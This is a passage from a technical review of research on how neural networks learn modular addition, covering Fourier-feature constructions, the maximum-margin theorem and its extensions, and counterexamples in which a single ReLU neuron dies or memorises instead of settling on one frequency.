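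The weakening factor therefore amounts to two extra waves, one peaking at 2a and the other at 2b. They come from squaring each input's wave separately. They don't contain φ, so balancing the phases does not remove them.

The last step is to add up the frequencies. As shown earlier, the sum of cos(2πkz/p) over all (p − 1)/2 frequencies is −½, plus p/2 if z is 0 modulo p. Applying this to each of the three waves gives Proposition 4.2 of He and colleagues. If every frequency has N neurons of equal strength with balanced, aligned phases, the score of candidate c is

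(AN/2) × [−1 + p/2 if c = a + b, + p/4 if c = 2a, + p/4 if c = 2b]

with all equalities modulo p. The scores have a main peak at the right answer and two side peaks that rise half as far above the floor.

For p = 7, a = 1 and b = 2, the side peaks are at 2 and 4. The table leaves out the common factor AN/2.

| Candidate | Wave at a + b | Wave at 2a | Wave at 2b | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 (right) | 3.00 | −0.25 | −0.25 | 2.50 |
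| 2 | −0.50 | 1.50 | −0.25 | 0.75 |
| 4 | −0.50 | −0.25 | 1.50 | 0.75 |
| 0, 1, 5, 6 | −0.50 | −0.25 | −0.25 | −1.00 |

The margin is 1.75, half of what it would be without the side peaks. It is much larger when a number is added to itself. For 1 + 1, all three peaks fall on 2, which scores 6 while every other candidate scores −1, so the margin is 7.

Using every frequency also compensates for pairs that are weak at some frequencies. For 1 + 2, frequencies 1, 2 and 3 have weakening factors of 0.81, 0.39 and 0.05, so frequency 3 contributes almost nothing. Every other pair of different numbers modulo 7 has the same three factors in some order, so the total is always 1.25. For any odd prime p, the total is (p − 2)/4.

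With the common factor restored, the margin for two different numbers is ANp/8, so the total probability the network gives to wrong answers is at most (p − 1)/(e^(ANp/8) + p − 1). For p = 23, N = 46 neurons per frequency and a strength of A = 0.1, this bound is below 0.005%.

In the hand-built networks with 128 neurons, the average loss was 1.64 with one frequency, 0.60 with two, 0.029 with four, 3.0 × 10⁻⁸ with eight and 7.4 × 10⁻¹⁵ with all 11. The transformers described earlier add accurately with only a few frequencies, so using every frequency is efficient but not necessary.

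The proposition assumes an exact balance of frequencies and phases, but He and colleagues saw only an approximate balance in their trained network.

### Gromov's explicit weights

Gromov gave the first explicit weights of this kind in January 2023. His network keeps separate weights for the two inputs, so each neuron has two input phases, φ₁ and φ₂. He draws both at random and sets the output phase to φ₁ + φ₂. The neurons cover all possible frequencies, and if there are more neurons than frequencies, each frequency appears several times with different phases. The modulus does not have to be prime.

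Expanding the square for one of these neurons gives nine waves. *To grok or not to grok* (2023) points out that the wanted wave, ½ cos ω(a + b − c), is the only one that doesn't depend on the neuron's phases. If the two input phases are independent, the other eight waves shift randomly from neuron to neuron and tend to cancel when the neurons are added together. One of these eight, now ¼ cos(ω(2a − c) + φ₁ − φ₂), caused the side peak at 2a. It doesn't cancel when both inputs share a phase, because φ₁ − φ₂ is then 0 in every neuron. With independent phases, the side peaks fade as the network gets wider, and the wanted wave has the same strength for every input pair.

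With random phases, the leftover waves never cancel exactly. They grow roughly with the square root of the number of neurons, while the wanted part of the score grows in proportion to that number, so quadrupling the neurons halves the relative error. Gromov found that trained networks reached perfect accuracy at smaller widths than his formula with random phases did, and he attributes this to the optimiser adjusting individual phases so that the leftover waves cancel more fully. In these networks, φ₁ + φ₂ minus the output phase clustered around 0, more tightly with AdamW than with plain gradient descent.

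The same method also computes a² + b² modulo p if we just replace a and b with their squares inside the input waves. Computing (a + b)² is harder, because the output weights have to undo the squaring and most squares have two square roots modulo p. Gromov's formula got only about half of these answers right.

Gromov found numerically that his weights for addition also work with ReLU, although they need more neurons than with the squared activation. The input weights are cosines, which may not be the best choice for ReLU. *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* rebuilt his network with 40 random seeds and several widths, and compared cosine input weights with square waves, which switch between two values. Square waves were more accurate with ReLU, and cosines were more accurate with the squared activation.

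### Exact solutions with few neurons

*Composing Global Solutions to Reasoning Tasks via Algebraic Objects in Neural Nets* (Tian, 2024) shows how to make the cancellation exact with only a few neurons per frequency. The network again has separate input weights and a squared activation. The loss is the squared distance between the scores and the correct one-hot answer, after subtracting the average from each.

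Tian first proves that this loss depends on the weights only through certain sums. Each sum adds up, over all neurons, the product of three of a neuron's Fourier coefficients. These are either one from each of its three weight lists, or two from one input list and one from the output list. Some sums measure the wanted waves, one for each frequency, and the rest measure unwanted waves. The loss is at its minimum if the wanted sums all equal 1, in suitable units, and the unwanted ones all equal 0.

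This suggests building a network from parts that each remove some of the unwanted waves. Tian defines two operations for combining networks:

- **Addition** puts the hidden neurons of two networks side by side in one layer. Each sum for the new network is the total of the two old sums.
- **Multiplication** makes a new neuron from every pair of neurons, one from each network, by multiplying their Fourier coefficients. Each sum for the new network is the product of the two old sums.

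If a sum is 0 for either network, it is also 0 for their product. So multiplying two partial solutions that remove different unwanted waves can give a solution that removes them all.

The three neurons with phases 0°, 120° and 240° are one such part. They remove everything except the squares of the separate inputs, which cause the side peaks. To remove these as well, we can multiply by a two-neuron network that keeps each neuron and adds a copy with the signs of v and w reversed. Together, a neuron and its copy give

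(u + v)² w − (u − v)² w = 4uvw

The squares of u and v are gone, leaving only the product of the two input waves with the output wave. The group has 3 × 2 = 6 neurons, and for waves of height 1 their total is exactly 3 cos ω(a + b − c), with no side peaks or weakening factor. Summing one such group for each frequency solves the whole task with 3(p − 1) neurons, which is 18 for p = 7 and 288 for p = 97.

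In a small experiment that fits this account, Tian trained a network with 20 neurons at p = 7, and each of the three frequencies ended up with six neurons. When he removed the part of the loss that penalises the squares of the separate inputs, each frequency ended up with three. He also proves that one or two neurons at a frequency cannot remove all the waves that mix the two inputs wrongly without also losing the wanted wave.

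Most frequencies need only four neurons each. A group of four, built as 2 × 2, leaves a wave that does not depend on the inputs, and a group of six at another frequency can cancel that wave. This mixed solution needs only 2p neurons, or 194 for p = 97. To cancel the wave, the six neurons must have output weights with components at other frequencies, so they are no longer strictly single-frequency neurons.

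### How often trained networks match

Tian compared these constructions with networks of 512 neurons, trained with weight decay on 90% of the table, for moduli 23, 71 and 127. For each frequency, he looked for a way to factor its group of neurons into smaller parts. Around 95% of these groups factored into 2 × 2 or 2 × 3 parts that matched the theory, with an error of about 0.04 for weights of size about 1.

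The share of groups with the four-neuron form rose from 47% at p = 23 to 73% at p = 71 and 83% at p = 127. The special six-neuron form that can cancel the leftover wave from these four-neuron groups appeared at an average of 1.2 to 1.4 frequencies per network, and the theory requires one. But the networks did not reach the minimum of 2p neurons, because other frequencies also had six neurons.

A network trained at p = 23 with at most six neurons at each of 11 frequencies would use no more than 66 of its 512 neurons. The network of He and colleagues had the same width and modulus but used all 512. The two experiments differ in activation, loss and weight sharing, so the comparison does not identify the cause. In Tian's setting, weight decay favours small groups. Doubling all of a neuron's weights multiplies its output by eight but its penalty by only four, so a few large neurons can produce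 the same output as many small ones with a smaller penalty. In his experiments, stronger weight decay produced smaller groups, until it became so strong that all the weights shrank to zero.

### What the constructions leave open

Proofs of this kind show that certain weights solve the task, but not that training will find them. Tian's algebra also gives an exact solution with p² neurons that stores the full table. Some of the combinations of single-frequency neurons that his method produces never appeared in his trained networks, and those that did appear tended to have unusually symmetric weights.

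Tian gives a partial explanation. If one exact solution is the product of a smaller exact solution and another network, a path of minimum loss connects the two solutions, so weight decay can favour the smaller one without making the answers worse. He did not prove that such a path leads from the stored table to the cosine solution. *Why Neural Network Can Discover Symbolic Structures with Gradient-based Training* (2025), which extends Tian's approach to a continuous description of the weights, acknowledges that there may also be exact solutions the algebra does not cover. To explain why trained networks have Fourier features, a proof must show either that cosine weights are best by some measure that training optimises, or that the training steps lead to them.

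## The margin-maximisation theorem

Morwani and colleagues proved that cosine weights maximise the normalised margin in one-hidden-layer networks with the squared activation. They calculated the largest margin that weights of a fixed total size can produce, and showed that a network can reach this margin only if all its neurons are single-frequency.

### What the theorem states

The theorem, number 7 in their paper, is about networks of the form

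f(a, b) = Σᵢ wᵢ (uᵢ(a) + vᵢ(b))²

with separate weight lists for the two inputs and no biases (constants added to a neuron's input). It has four further conditions:

- The modulus p is a prime greater than 2.
- The data are the full table of p² sums.
- The network has at least 4(p − 1) hidden neurons.
- The L₂,₃ norm measures the total size of the weights.

The L₂,₃ norm combines the weights in two steps. The size s of a neuron is the square root of the sum of the squares of its 3p weights. The norm of the whole network is then the cube root of s₁³ + s₂³ + … + sₘ³. The ordinary L2 norm would be the square root of s₁² + s₂² + … + sₘ².

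Under these conditions, the largest margin of any network with norm 1 is

γ* = √(2/27) / (√p (p − 1))

In a network that reaches this margin, every neuron whose weights are not all zero has the form

u(a) = A cos(2πka/p + φ₁)
v(b) = A cos(2πkb/p + φ₂)
w(c) = A cos(2πkc/p + φ₁ + φ₂)

All three lists have the same frequency k and height A, and their phases are aligned. The theorem also states that each of the (p − 1)/2 frequencies appears in at least one neuron.

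| Modulus p | Frequencies | Neurons required by the theorem | Largest margin γ* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 3 | 24 | 0.0171 |
| 23 | 11 | 88 | 0.00258 |
| 71 | 35 | 280 | 0.000461 |
| 113 | 56 | 448 | 0.000229 |

The margins are small because a norm of 1 allows only small weights. Multiplying every weight by c multiplies the margin by c³, so the best network for p = 7 needs a norm of about 8.4 to score every right answer 10 points above the wrong ones.

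### Why a weak penalty favours a large margin

Training lowers a loss and does not maximise the margin directly. Morwani and colleagues connect the two using a theorem by Wei and colleagues (2019) about the cross-entropy loss plus a penalty on the norm of the weights. The theorem applies to homogeneous networks, in which multiplying all the weights by c multiplies the output by a fixed power of c. This power, called the degree of homogeneity, is 3 for the squared activation, because the squaring contributes c² and the output weights contribute another c.

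Wei and colleagues consider the weights that minimise the sum of loss and penalty. As the penalty strength goes to zero, the normalised margin of these weights approaches the largest possible value. This holds for any norm, as long as some weights classify all the data correctly.

Once a network gets every sum right, its loss on a sum shrinks roughly like e^(−margin) as the margin grows. A very weak penalty lets the weights grow large, and nearly all the remaining loss then comes from the sums with the smallest margin. Two networks with the same smallest margin have similar losses, so the penalty favours the one with smaller weights, which therefore has the larger normalised margin.

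### Reducing the problem to single neurons

A network's margin is hard to maximise directly because it depends on which sum is worst and which wrong answer scores highest for that sum. The proof instead averages over the sums and over the wrong answers.

A network's smallest margin is never larger than its average margin over the p² sums. Similarly, the highest wrong score is never lower than the average wrong score. Morwani and colleagues define the class-weighted margin of a sum as the right answer's score minus a weighted average of the wrong answers' scores, and for modular addition they give all p − 1 wrong answers equal weight. For every network, therefore,

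smallest margin ≤ average margin ≤ average class-weighted margin

The last quantity is much easier to maximise because it is a sum of one contribution from each neuron. One can first find the best possible neuron, then work out how to combine neurons.

The resulting upper limit is the true maximum if at least one network turns both inequalities into equalities. Such a network consists of best possible neurons, has the same margin on every sum, and gives all wrong answers the same score. Its smallest margin equals the upper limit, so no other network can have a larger one.

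Morwani and colleagues call this network, together with the weighting of the sums, a certificate pair. In general, the pair is a network θ* and a probability distribution q* over the data. The network must have the highest average margin under q*, and q* must give θ* the lowest average margin that any distribution can. They guessed from the symmetry of the addition table that q* is uniform, then checked that it meets both conditions.

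One certificate pair is enough to describe all the optimal networks. Any other network with the same smallest margin must also turn both inequalities into equalities, so every neuron is optimal, the margin is the same on every sum, and all wrong answers to a given sum get the same score. Networks that apply the same weights to both inputs, like that of He and colleagues, therefore can't be optimal, because their scores have side peaks at 2a and 2b.

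### Why one frequency is best

The square in a neuron's output expands into u(a)² + v(b)² + 2u(a)v(b). The two squared terms contribute nothing to the average class-weighted margin. For a fixed a, the right answer a + b runs through all the residues as b does, so the term u(a)²w(c), averaged over b, adds the same amount to the output for the right answer as to the outputs for wrong ones. The same is true of v(b)²w(c) for a fixed b. Only the product term 2u(a)v(b)w(c) can contribute to the margin.

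Rewriting the three lists with their Fourier coefficients turns the neuron's average class-weighted margin into

2/((p − 1)p²) × Σ û(j) v̂(j) ŵ(−j), summed over all j except 0

Each term multiplies coefficients of the same frequency, because the product of waves with different frequencies, such as 3 in u and 5 in v, averages to zero over the table. The coefficients at j = 0 drop out because constant shifts do not favour the right answer.

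The terms for j and p − j are complex conjugates, so they combine into one real term for each frequency k:

4/((p − 1)p²) × Σₖ |û(k)| |v̂(k)| |ŵ(k)| cos(θᵤ(k) + θᵥ(k) − θ_w(k))

The angles θ are the phases of the three waves. Changing a phase does not change the size of the weights, so the best neuron aligns its phases to make each cosine equal to 1.

The remaining choice is how to distribute the Fourier power among the frequencies. By Plancherel's theorem, the total power of a list is p times the sum of its squared entries, so a neuron of size 1 has total power p. Half of this power is at frequencies 1 to (p − 1)/2 and half is at their mirror images, which leaves p/2 to distribute among the (p − 1)/2 frequencies.

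First consider a single frequency at which the three lists have total power z. By the inequality between arithmetic and geometric means, the product of three positive numbers with a fixed sum is largest when they are equal. The product |û| |v̂| |ŵ| is therefore at most (z/3)^(3/2), and it reaches this value only if all three lists have the same power. This is why A is the same for u, v and w.

A frequency with power z contributes in proportion to z^(3/2), so doubling its power multiplies its contribution by about 2.83. Because this function is convex, putting all the power at one frequency is better than dividing it. An equal split among r frequencies gives only r × (1/r)^(3/2) = 1/√r of the maximum, or about 0.71 for two frequencies. Morwani and colleagues prove the general case with the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality.

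With all the power at one frequency, each list has |û(k)|² = p/6, and the neuron's average class-weighted margin is

4/((p − 1)p²) × (p/6)^(3/2) = √(2/27) / (√p (p − 1))

This is γ*. The single frequency arises because the benefit comes from multiplying three lists, so it grows with the cube of a wave's height, while the sum of squared weights grows only with the square.

### Combining the neurons

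A single neuron of this kind cannot compute modular addition, so the proof still needs a network of such neurons that gives every sum the same margin and all wrong answers the same score. For each frequency k, Morwani and colleagues expand cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p) into four products of the form uvw, where u depends on a, v on b and w on c, and each factor is a cosine or a sine. As in Tian's construction, each product takes two neurons, whose other terms cancel to leave 4uvw. This makes eight neurons per frequency, or 4(p − 1) in total, which is the width in the theorem.

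Adding up all the frequencies gives (p − 1)/2 for the right answer and −½ for every wrong one, the same pattern as before, with one peak and equal values elsewhere. (The paper's appendix gives 0 for the wrong answers, but the proof only requires these values to be equal.) All the conditions for the certificate therefore hold.

For p = 7, if all 24 neurons have the same size and the network's norm is 1, each wave has an amplitude of about 0.107. Each frequency k then contributes 4 × 0.107³ ≈ 0.0049 times cos(2πk(a + b − c)/7). The cosines for the three frequencies sum to 3 at the correct c and −0.5 at every other c, a difference of 3.5. The margin is therefore 3.5 × 0.0049 ≈ 0.0171, which matches the formula.

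The width of 4(p − 1) is sufficient but not necessary. Tian's groups of six neurons, described in the previous section, also consist of aligned single-frequency neurons and leave no side peaks, so they meet the same conditions with 3(p − 1) neurons.

The last part of the proof shows that an optimal network uses every frequency. For each pair (a, b), such a network gives all the wrong answers the same score and the right answer a score that is higher by γ*. As a function of a, b and c, this extra score is nonzero only when c = a + b, and it contains every frequency at the same strength. Since each neuron supplies only one frequency, every frequency needs at least one neuron.

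Although the theorem does not state it, this argument also shows that the neurons' cubed sizes must add up to the same total at every frequency, because a neuron's contribution to the spike is proportional to the cube of its size. For p = 7, each of the three frequencies has exactly a third of the overall total. The number of neurons per frequency can still differ if the neurons differ in size.

### Why the norm uses cubes

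Morwani and colleagues chose the outer exponent of the norm, 3, to match the network's degree of homogeneity. A neuron of size s contributes s³ times as much to the average class-weighted margin as it would at size 1. Because the norm also sums cubes, a network of the best possible neurons has the same average margin however a fixed total norm is divided among them. The proof relies on this freedom to spread the neurons over all frequencies and phases, so that the wrong answers all get the same score.

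With the ordinary L2 norm, the sum of the squared sizes is fixed instead. A single neuron of size 1 contributes 1³ = 1 (in units of the best neuron's value), while 24 equal neurons, each of size 1/√24, contribute a total of 24 × (1/√24)³ ≈ 0.20. The upper limit is therefore set by a one-neuron network, which cannot get the table right, so no working network reaches it. By contrast, an outer exponent above 3 forces all the neurons to be the same size.

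Ordinary weight decay corresponds to the L2 norm, so the theorem does not cover a network with the squared activation and ordinary weight decay, even if the network is wide and trains on the full table. Edelman and colleagues note that ReLU networks of this form have degree 2, so the L2 norm is the natural one for them, but the Fourier calculation above uses the square and does not carry over to ReLU.

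### Where the proof uses a prime modulus

Morwani and colleagues state the theorem for prime p, but their proof in Appendix F never uses primality. The Fourier transform and Plancherel's theorem work for any modulus, and the pairing of j with p − j and the constant floor of −½ require only an odd one.

The theorem also holds for odd composite moduli such as 9 and 15. With modulus 9, the wave of frequency 3 has the same value at 0, 3 and 6, but the proof only requires that all the frequencies together separate the residues.

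The proof does not extend directly to an even modulus n. The frequency n/2 is its own negative modulo n, and its wave alternates between +1 and −1. The wave's power is not split between two coefficients, so a neuron with this wave has an average class-weighted margin √2 times that of a neuron at any other frequency. Under the uniform weighting, only these neurons would maximise that margin, but they encode only whether a number is even or odd and cannot solve the table. A proof for even moduli would have to weight the wrong answers differently.

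### The margin of a stored table

The weights that Morwani and colleagues construct to store the whole table with the squared activation use two neurons for each pair (a₀, b₀):

| | First input list u | Second input list v | Output list w |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron 1 | 1 at a₀ | 1 at b₀ | ¼ at the right answer |
| Neuron 2 | 1 at a₀ | −1 at b₀ | −¼ at the right answer |

All other entries are 0. For the input (a₀, b₀), neuron 1 adds ¼ × 2² = 1 to the right answer's score and neuron 2 adds nothing. If only one of the two inputs matches, the neurons contribute ¼ and −¼, which cancel. The network therefore gives every right answer a score of 1 and every wrong answer 0. It has 2p² neurons, and each list has only one nonzero entry, so all frequencies are equally strong in it. The same construction can store any table, including one filled in at random.

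The paper notes that such solutions have a smaller margin, and its formulas let us calculate how much smaller. Each neuron has size √(1 + 1 + 1/16) ≈ 1.44, so scaling the network to norm 1 gives a margin of about 0.169/p². For p = 7, this is 0.0034, about a fifth of the maximum. The stored table needs a norm of about 14.3 to put every right answer 10 points ahead, while the cosine network needs about 8.4.

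Part of the gap comes from the choice of weights. Giving the three lists equal size and subtracting their averages keeps the answers correct and raises the margin to √(2/(p − 1)) times the maximum. That fraction falls from 58% for p = 7 to 13% for p = 113, so the cosine network's advantage grows with the modulus. This is the same 1/√r loss as before, with the power spread over all r = (p − 1)/2 frequencies.

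### Tests on trained networks

Morwani and colleagues trained two networks, each with 500 neurons, on the full table for p = 71, using gradient descent for 40,000 steps. They doubled the learning rate ten times, from 0.05 to 51.2, because the gradients shrink exponentially as the loss falls. One network had the squared activation and an L₂,₃ penalty, as in the theorem, and the other had ReLU and an ordinary L2 penalty. The penalty strength was 0.0001 in both.

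They measured the largest share of Fourier power in each neuron's input weights:

| Activation and penalty | Largest power share after training | Neurons per frequency |
|---|---|---|
| Square, L₂,₃ | Almost exactly 1 for all neurons | Close to uniform |
| ReLU, L2 | Concentrated around 0.9 | Close to uniform |

The normalised margin of the network with the squared activation rose during training and levelled off at the predicted maximum. Edelman and colleagues show the same for p = 23. The test is demanding because the theorem predicts the exact value of the maximum, and a network with mixed frequencies would stay below it.

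The theorem does not explain the ReLU result. The input weights are close to waves but not smooth, which Edelman and colleagues suspect is due to the kink in ReLU. The square waves that worked better than cosines with ReLU have about 81% of their power at their main frequency, and a cosine has all of its power there, so a share of 0.9 lies between the two.

### More than two inputs

Li, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *Fourier Circuits in Neural Networks and Transformers*, extended the theorem to sums of k numbers, (a₁ + a₂ + … + aₖ) mod p. Each neuron now has k input lists, and the activation is the k-th power:

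(u₁(a₁) + u₂(a₂) + … + uₖ(aₖ))ᵏ w(c)

The degree of homogeneity is k + 1, so the norm adds up the neuron sizes to the power k + 1. For networks with at least 2^(2k−2)(p − 1) neurons, the largest margin is

γ* = 2(k!) / ((2k + 2)^((k+1)/2) (p − 1) p^((k−1)/2))

When k = 2, this is Morwani and colleagues' formula. As in their result, every neuron has one frequency, its output phase is the sum of its k input phases, and every frequency appears in at least one neuron.

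The proof follows the same steps. Expanding the k-th power and averaging leaves only the product of all k inputs, because any term that omits an input contributes equally to right and wrong answers. The pressure towards a single frequency increases with the number of inputs, because each neuron multiplies k + 1 lists. An equal split between two frequencies gives 71% of the maximum for k = 2, but only 35% for k = 4.

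The required width grows from 4(p − 1) for two inputs to 16(p − 1) for three, 64(p − 1) for four and 256(p − 1) for five. The cosine of a sum of k inputs minus c expands into 2ᵏ products, and the construction uses 2^(k−1) neurons for each product. This shows that an exponential number of neurons is enough but does not show that it is necessary, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that their bound may not be the tightest.

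They tested the theorem with four inputs modulo 47, using exactly the 64 × 46 = 2,944 neurons it requires. After training, nearly all the power in each neuron's input weights was at one frequency, and the neurons were spread almost evenly over the 23 frequencies. Experiments with three inputs modulo 97 and five inputs modulo 23 gave similar results.

These networks trained on half of the 4.9 million possible inputs, whereas the theorem assumes all of them. The main text describes the optimiser as stochastic gradient descent, but the appendix lists settings for AdamW, a variant with adaptive step sizes and weight decay. The results suggest that the pattern survives some departures from the theorem's conditions. The experiments still kept the activation matched to the task. Raising to the k-th power is what makes a neuron produce the product of all k inputs, and few networks outside such studies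 have an activation tailored in this way.

Li and colleagues also trained one-layer transformers with 160 attention heads on four inputs modulo 31. In each head, a matrix formed from the key and query weights determines how strongly one input symbol attends to another. Plotted over pairs of residues, these matrices looked like two-dimensional cosine waves. Transformers with three inputs modulo 61 and five inputs modulo 17 had similar patterns. The paper proves no theorem about attention and reports no tests in which deleting the waves harms the transformer, so this evidence is weaker than what Nanda and colleagues found for their two-input network.

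Li and colleagues also found that two-layer transformers showed weaker grokking as the number of inputs rose from two to five. They suggest that with more inputs, a network has to learn features early because it cannot fit the data without them, but they say their theorem does not fully explain the result. As they added inputs, they also lowered the modulus from 97 to 5 to keep the data sets roughly similar in size, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of the number of inputs.

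### Other groups

Morwani and colleagues prove a similar theorem for some other finite groups. A group is a set with a rule for combining two elements into a third, such as the integers under modular addition, or the reorderings of five objects, where the rule is to carry out one reordering after another. A group's irreducible representations correspond to the frequencies in modular addition. They are the basic ways of assigning matrices to elements so that multiplying matrices matches combining elements. The theorem applies to groups whose irreducible representations are all real, again with the squared activation and the L₂,₃ norm. In a maximum-margin network, each neuron's weights come from a single representation, and every representation except the trivial one appears, provided that the network is wide enough (1,190 neurons for reorderings of five objects) and the group satisfies a condition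 on its representations. This condition holds for reorderings of up to five objects. Networks trained on reorderings of three, four and five objects approached the predicted margin and had neurons with a single representation. In groups that fail the condition, the neurons of an optimal network can still have one representation each, but some representations may be missing.

### Does training reach the optimum?

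Morwani and colleagues present their theorem as an explanation of the waves that Nanda and colleagues found in a transformer. The theorem explains why a network might use waves, but it also predicts that every frequency appears, whereas the transformer used only five of its 56. The theorem does not cover this transformer, which has attention and ReLU neurons and was trained with ordinary weight decay on only part of the addition table. It also cannot explain why a network gets held-out sums right, because it assumes that the training data include every sum.

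Even when all the conditions hold, the theorem describes only the globally optimal weights in the limit where the penalty vanishes. Gradient descent follows the local slope of the loss, so it can in principle end up elsewhere.

The general results about gradient descent are weaker. Lyu and Li (2019), whose work Morwani and colleagues summarise, studied homogeneous networks trained without a penalty. Once the loss is low enough, the direction of the weights tends towards that of a point satisfying the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions for the largest margin. These are first-order conditions that the global maximum satisfies, but local maxima and some points that are not maxima can satisfy them too. Their result also concerns the margin under the L2 norm, while the theorem uses a different norm.

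The improved version of the stored table satisfies the KKT conditions under both norms, although it has no preferred frequency and, for p = 113, reaches only 13% of the largest L₂,₃ margin. In this version, the three lists of each neuron have equal size and an average of zero. All sums have the same margin, all wrong answers tie, and each neuron has equal Fourier power at all frequencies. The conditions hold because the gradient of the average class-weighted margin with respect to each neuron's weights points in the same direction as those weights, so no small change improves that margin to first order without making the weights larger.

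This point is unstable because moving a little power from one frequency to another within a neuron raises its average class-weighted margin. Training from random weights may therefore be unlikely to end there, but the KKT result alone does not rule this out.

According to Morwani and colleagues, Chizat and Bach (2020) proved the stronger result that infinitely wide networks of degree 2 reach the global maximum margin if they start from suitable random weights. ReLU networks have degree 2, but the Fourier theorem covers only networks with the squared activation, which have degree 3. The two results therefore do not together prove, for either activation, that training produces single-frequency neurons.

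The best evidence that training can reach the optimum is therefore experimental. At p = 23 and p = 71, the margin rose to the predicted maximum. The networks were trained with the penalty that matches the theorem, so the result does not show what happens under ordinary weight decay or with no penalty.

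## When single-frequency neurons do not emerge

The margin theorem requires at least 4(p − 1) neurons, the full addition table and a penalty on the weights. Researchers have studied cases where such conditions fail: a network with only one neuron, training on part of the table or with wrong labels, and a learning method that has no neurons.

### One neuron that switches itself off

Memana proved in August 2026 that, for every prime p ≥ 5, a single ReLU neuron trained on modular addition does not always settle on one frequency. The question came from a public collection of open problems about AI systems kept by Levine, who invites mathematicians to work on such problems in *Math for AI Safety* (2026). Claude Fable 5, a language model, wrote this problem under Levine's direction.

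The neuron gives candidate c the score ReLU(u(a) + v(b)) w(c). It trains on the full table by gradient flow (gradient descent in the limit of infinitely small steps), with cross-entropy loss and no weight decay. One neuron cannot learn the table, so the problem concerns only the direction of its weights (the weights scaled to norm 1). The question is whether this direction converges to a limit whose Fourier power, apart from constants, is all at one frequency. The problem excludes neurons that are inactive for every pair at the start, since their weights never change.

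Memana's counterexample starts with exactly one active pair, (0, 0). Here is a case with p = 7:

| Weights | At the start | At the end |
|---|---|---|
| u(0) and v(0) | 0.5 | 0 |
| All other entries of u and v | −1 | −1 |
| w(0) | −1 | −0.70 |
| All other entries of w | 0 | −0.05 |

At the start, the input to the ReLU is 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 for the pair (0, 0) and negative for every other pair, so only (0, 0) affects the training. The correct answer for this pair is 0, but w(0) is the lowest output weight, so the neuron lowers the correct answer's score. Either raising w(0) or making the neuron less active would reduce the loss, and gradient flow does both at once.

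To see which happens first, let s = u(0) + v(0) be the neuron's activity on this pair. Let g be the amount by which the other output weights exceed w(0), and let π be the probability that the network gives the right answer. Then

ds/dt = −(2/p²)(1 − π) g
dg/dt = −(1/(p(p − 1)))(1 − π) s

Dividing one equation by the other shows that g² − (p/(2(p − 1))) s² stays constant. In the example, its value is 1 − 7/12 ≈ 0.42, so g is still about 0.65 when s reaches 0. The neuron switches off while its output weights still favour the wrong answers. By Memana's bound, this happens within about 44 units of training time. From then on the neuron outputs 0 for every pair, so its weights receive no gradient and stop changing.

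The same happens for any p ≥ 5 if the initial g² is larger than p/(2(p − 1)) times the initial s². If the initial g² is smaller, g reaches 0 while the neuron is still active, and the neuron begins to favour the right answer.

Each frozen list is a spike at residue 0, so its power is divided equally among the frequencies. Each frequency's share is 2/(p − 1), which is one third for p = 7.

### Why the failure has positive probability

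The argument still holds if the starting weights differ slightly from the values in the table, which random weights have zero probability of matching exactly. The other pairs start below zero by a clear margin, and s is falling at a nonzero speed when it reaches 0. Slightly different starting weights therefore follow nearly the same path, switch off at nearly the same time, and end with nearly the same Fourier power.

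The failure thus occurs throughout a region of starting weights around the example. A Gaussian distribution gives every such region a positive probability, even if we count only neurons active at the start. This refutes the claim that a neuron settles on one frequency with probability 1.

### Stronger versions of the counterexample

One objection is that ReLU has no derivative at exactly 0, where the neuron switches off. Memana's main proof sets the slope there to 0, but gradient flow allows any value from 0 to 1. An appendix proves that for some region of starting weights, the neuron dies whichever slope one chooses. It also extends the result in three directions:

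- **A neuron that stays active.** If w(0) starts as the highest output weight and the pair (0, 0) is active enough, training makes the neuron ever more active on this pair. Raising u(0) also raises u(0) + v(b) for the other pairs that contain this 0. Once such a sum reaches 0, the loss pushes it back, because the neuron would favour 0 over the pair's right answer. These pairs stay stuck at 0 while the weights grow without limit. The neuron memorises one table entry, and its power again approaches 2/(p − 1) at every frequency.
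- **Smooth activation functions.** The neuron can also die if the activation function is smooth, provided that it is exactly 0 for all negative inputs. In this case its activity fades towards 0 without reaching it in finite time.
- **Gradient descent with a fixed step size.** If s is small enough, the first step overshoots and makes the neuron inactive for every pair. With a learning rate of 0.1 and the output weights in the table above, any starting s below about 0.0035 is small enough.

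In the memorising case, the loss approaches (p² − 1)/p² times log p. For p = 7, this limit is 1.906, barely below the loss of 1.946 for a network that gives all seven answers equal probability.

GPT-5.6 Sol, another language model, developed these stronger results in conversation with Memana and drafted the appendix, which he reviewed and edited. He worked out the main theorem himself, with some help from the model.

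### How far the counterexample reaches

Memana does not calculate how often a neuron fails in this way, but his starting conditions are rare. All his constructions begin with exactly one active pair. Any positive entry in one input list forms an active pair with any positive entry in the other, so there can be exactly one active pair only if each list has exactly one positive entry or one of the lists has none. With independent Gaussian weights, this has probability at most 2/2ᵖ + p²/4ᵖ, which is less than 2% for p = 7 and about one in four million for p = 23. Neurons that start with more active pairs might also die or memorise, so this does not bound the overall failure rate.

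The result also covers only a network with one neuron. In a wider network, a neuron that is inactive for every pair would still receive no gradient, but the other neurons affect the loss and therefore whether a neuron reaches that state. Weight decay would shrink all of a dead neuron's weights toward zero by the same factor, so its spikes would not turn into waves.

The proofs require an activation function that is exactly 0 for negative inputs, so the question remains open for softplus, log(1 + eˣ), which is positive everywhere. The proofs also do not cover momentum, Adam or training on small batches. A follow-up problem in Levine's collection is to find the probabilities of a single neuron's possible outcomes. In September 2026, Levine also listed a broader question as open: which representations does a one-hidden-layer network learn when it trains on a finite group with weight decay, and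 with what probability? For modular addition, the question is which frequencies the network learns, and with what probability.

### Grokking on three quarters of the table

In a milder exception, neurons trained on only part of the table carry several frequencies for a time. To study grokking, He and colleagues trained a network with 512 ReLU neurons on 75% of the pairs modulo 23, with a weight decay of 2.0. The three stages of grokking they describe, outlined earlier, come from this run.

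During memorisation, the network gets all the training pairs right, and its test accuracy rises to about 70%. This rise comes only from the network's symmetry, not from partial generalisation. The network gives (a, b) and (b, a) the same answer, so it gets a held-out pair right if the swapped pair is in the training set. On average, this is true of about 72% of the held-out pairs, and the network fails completely on the rest.

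The network first learns the pairs that appear in both orders in the training set, and masters them after about 1,000 steps. Meanwhile, its accuracy on training pairs that appear in only one order falls to zero, and it learns these later. This is probably because a pair that appears in both orders counts twice in the loss.

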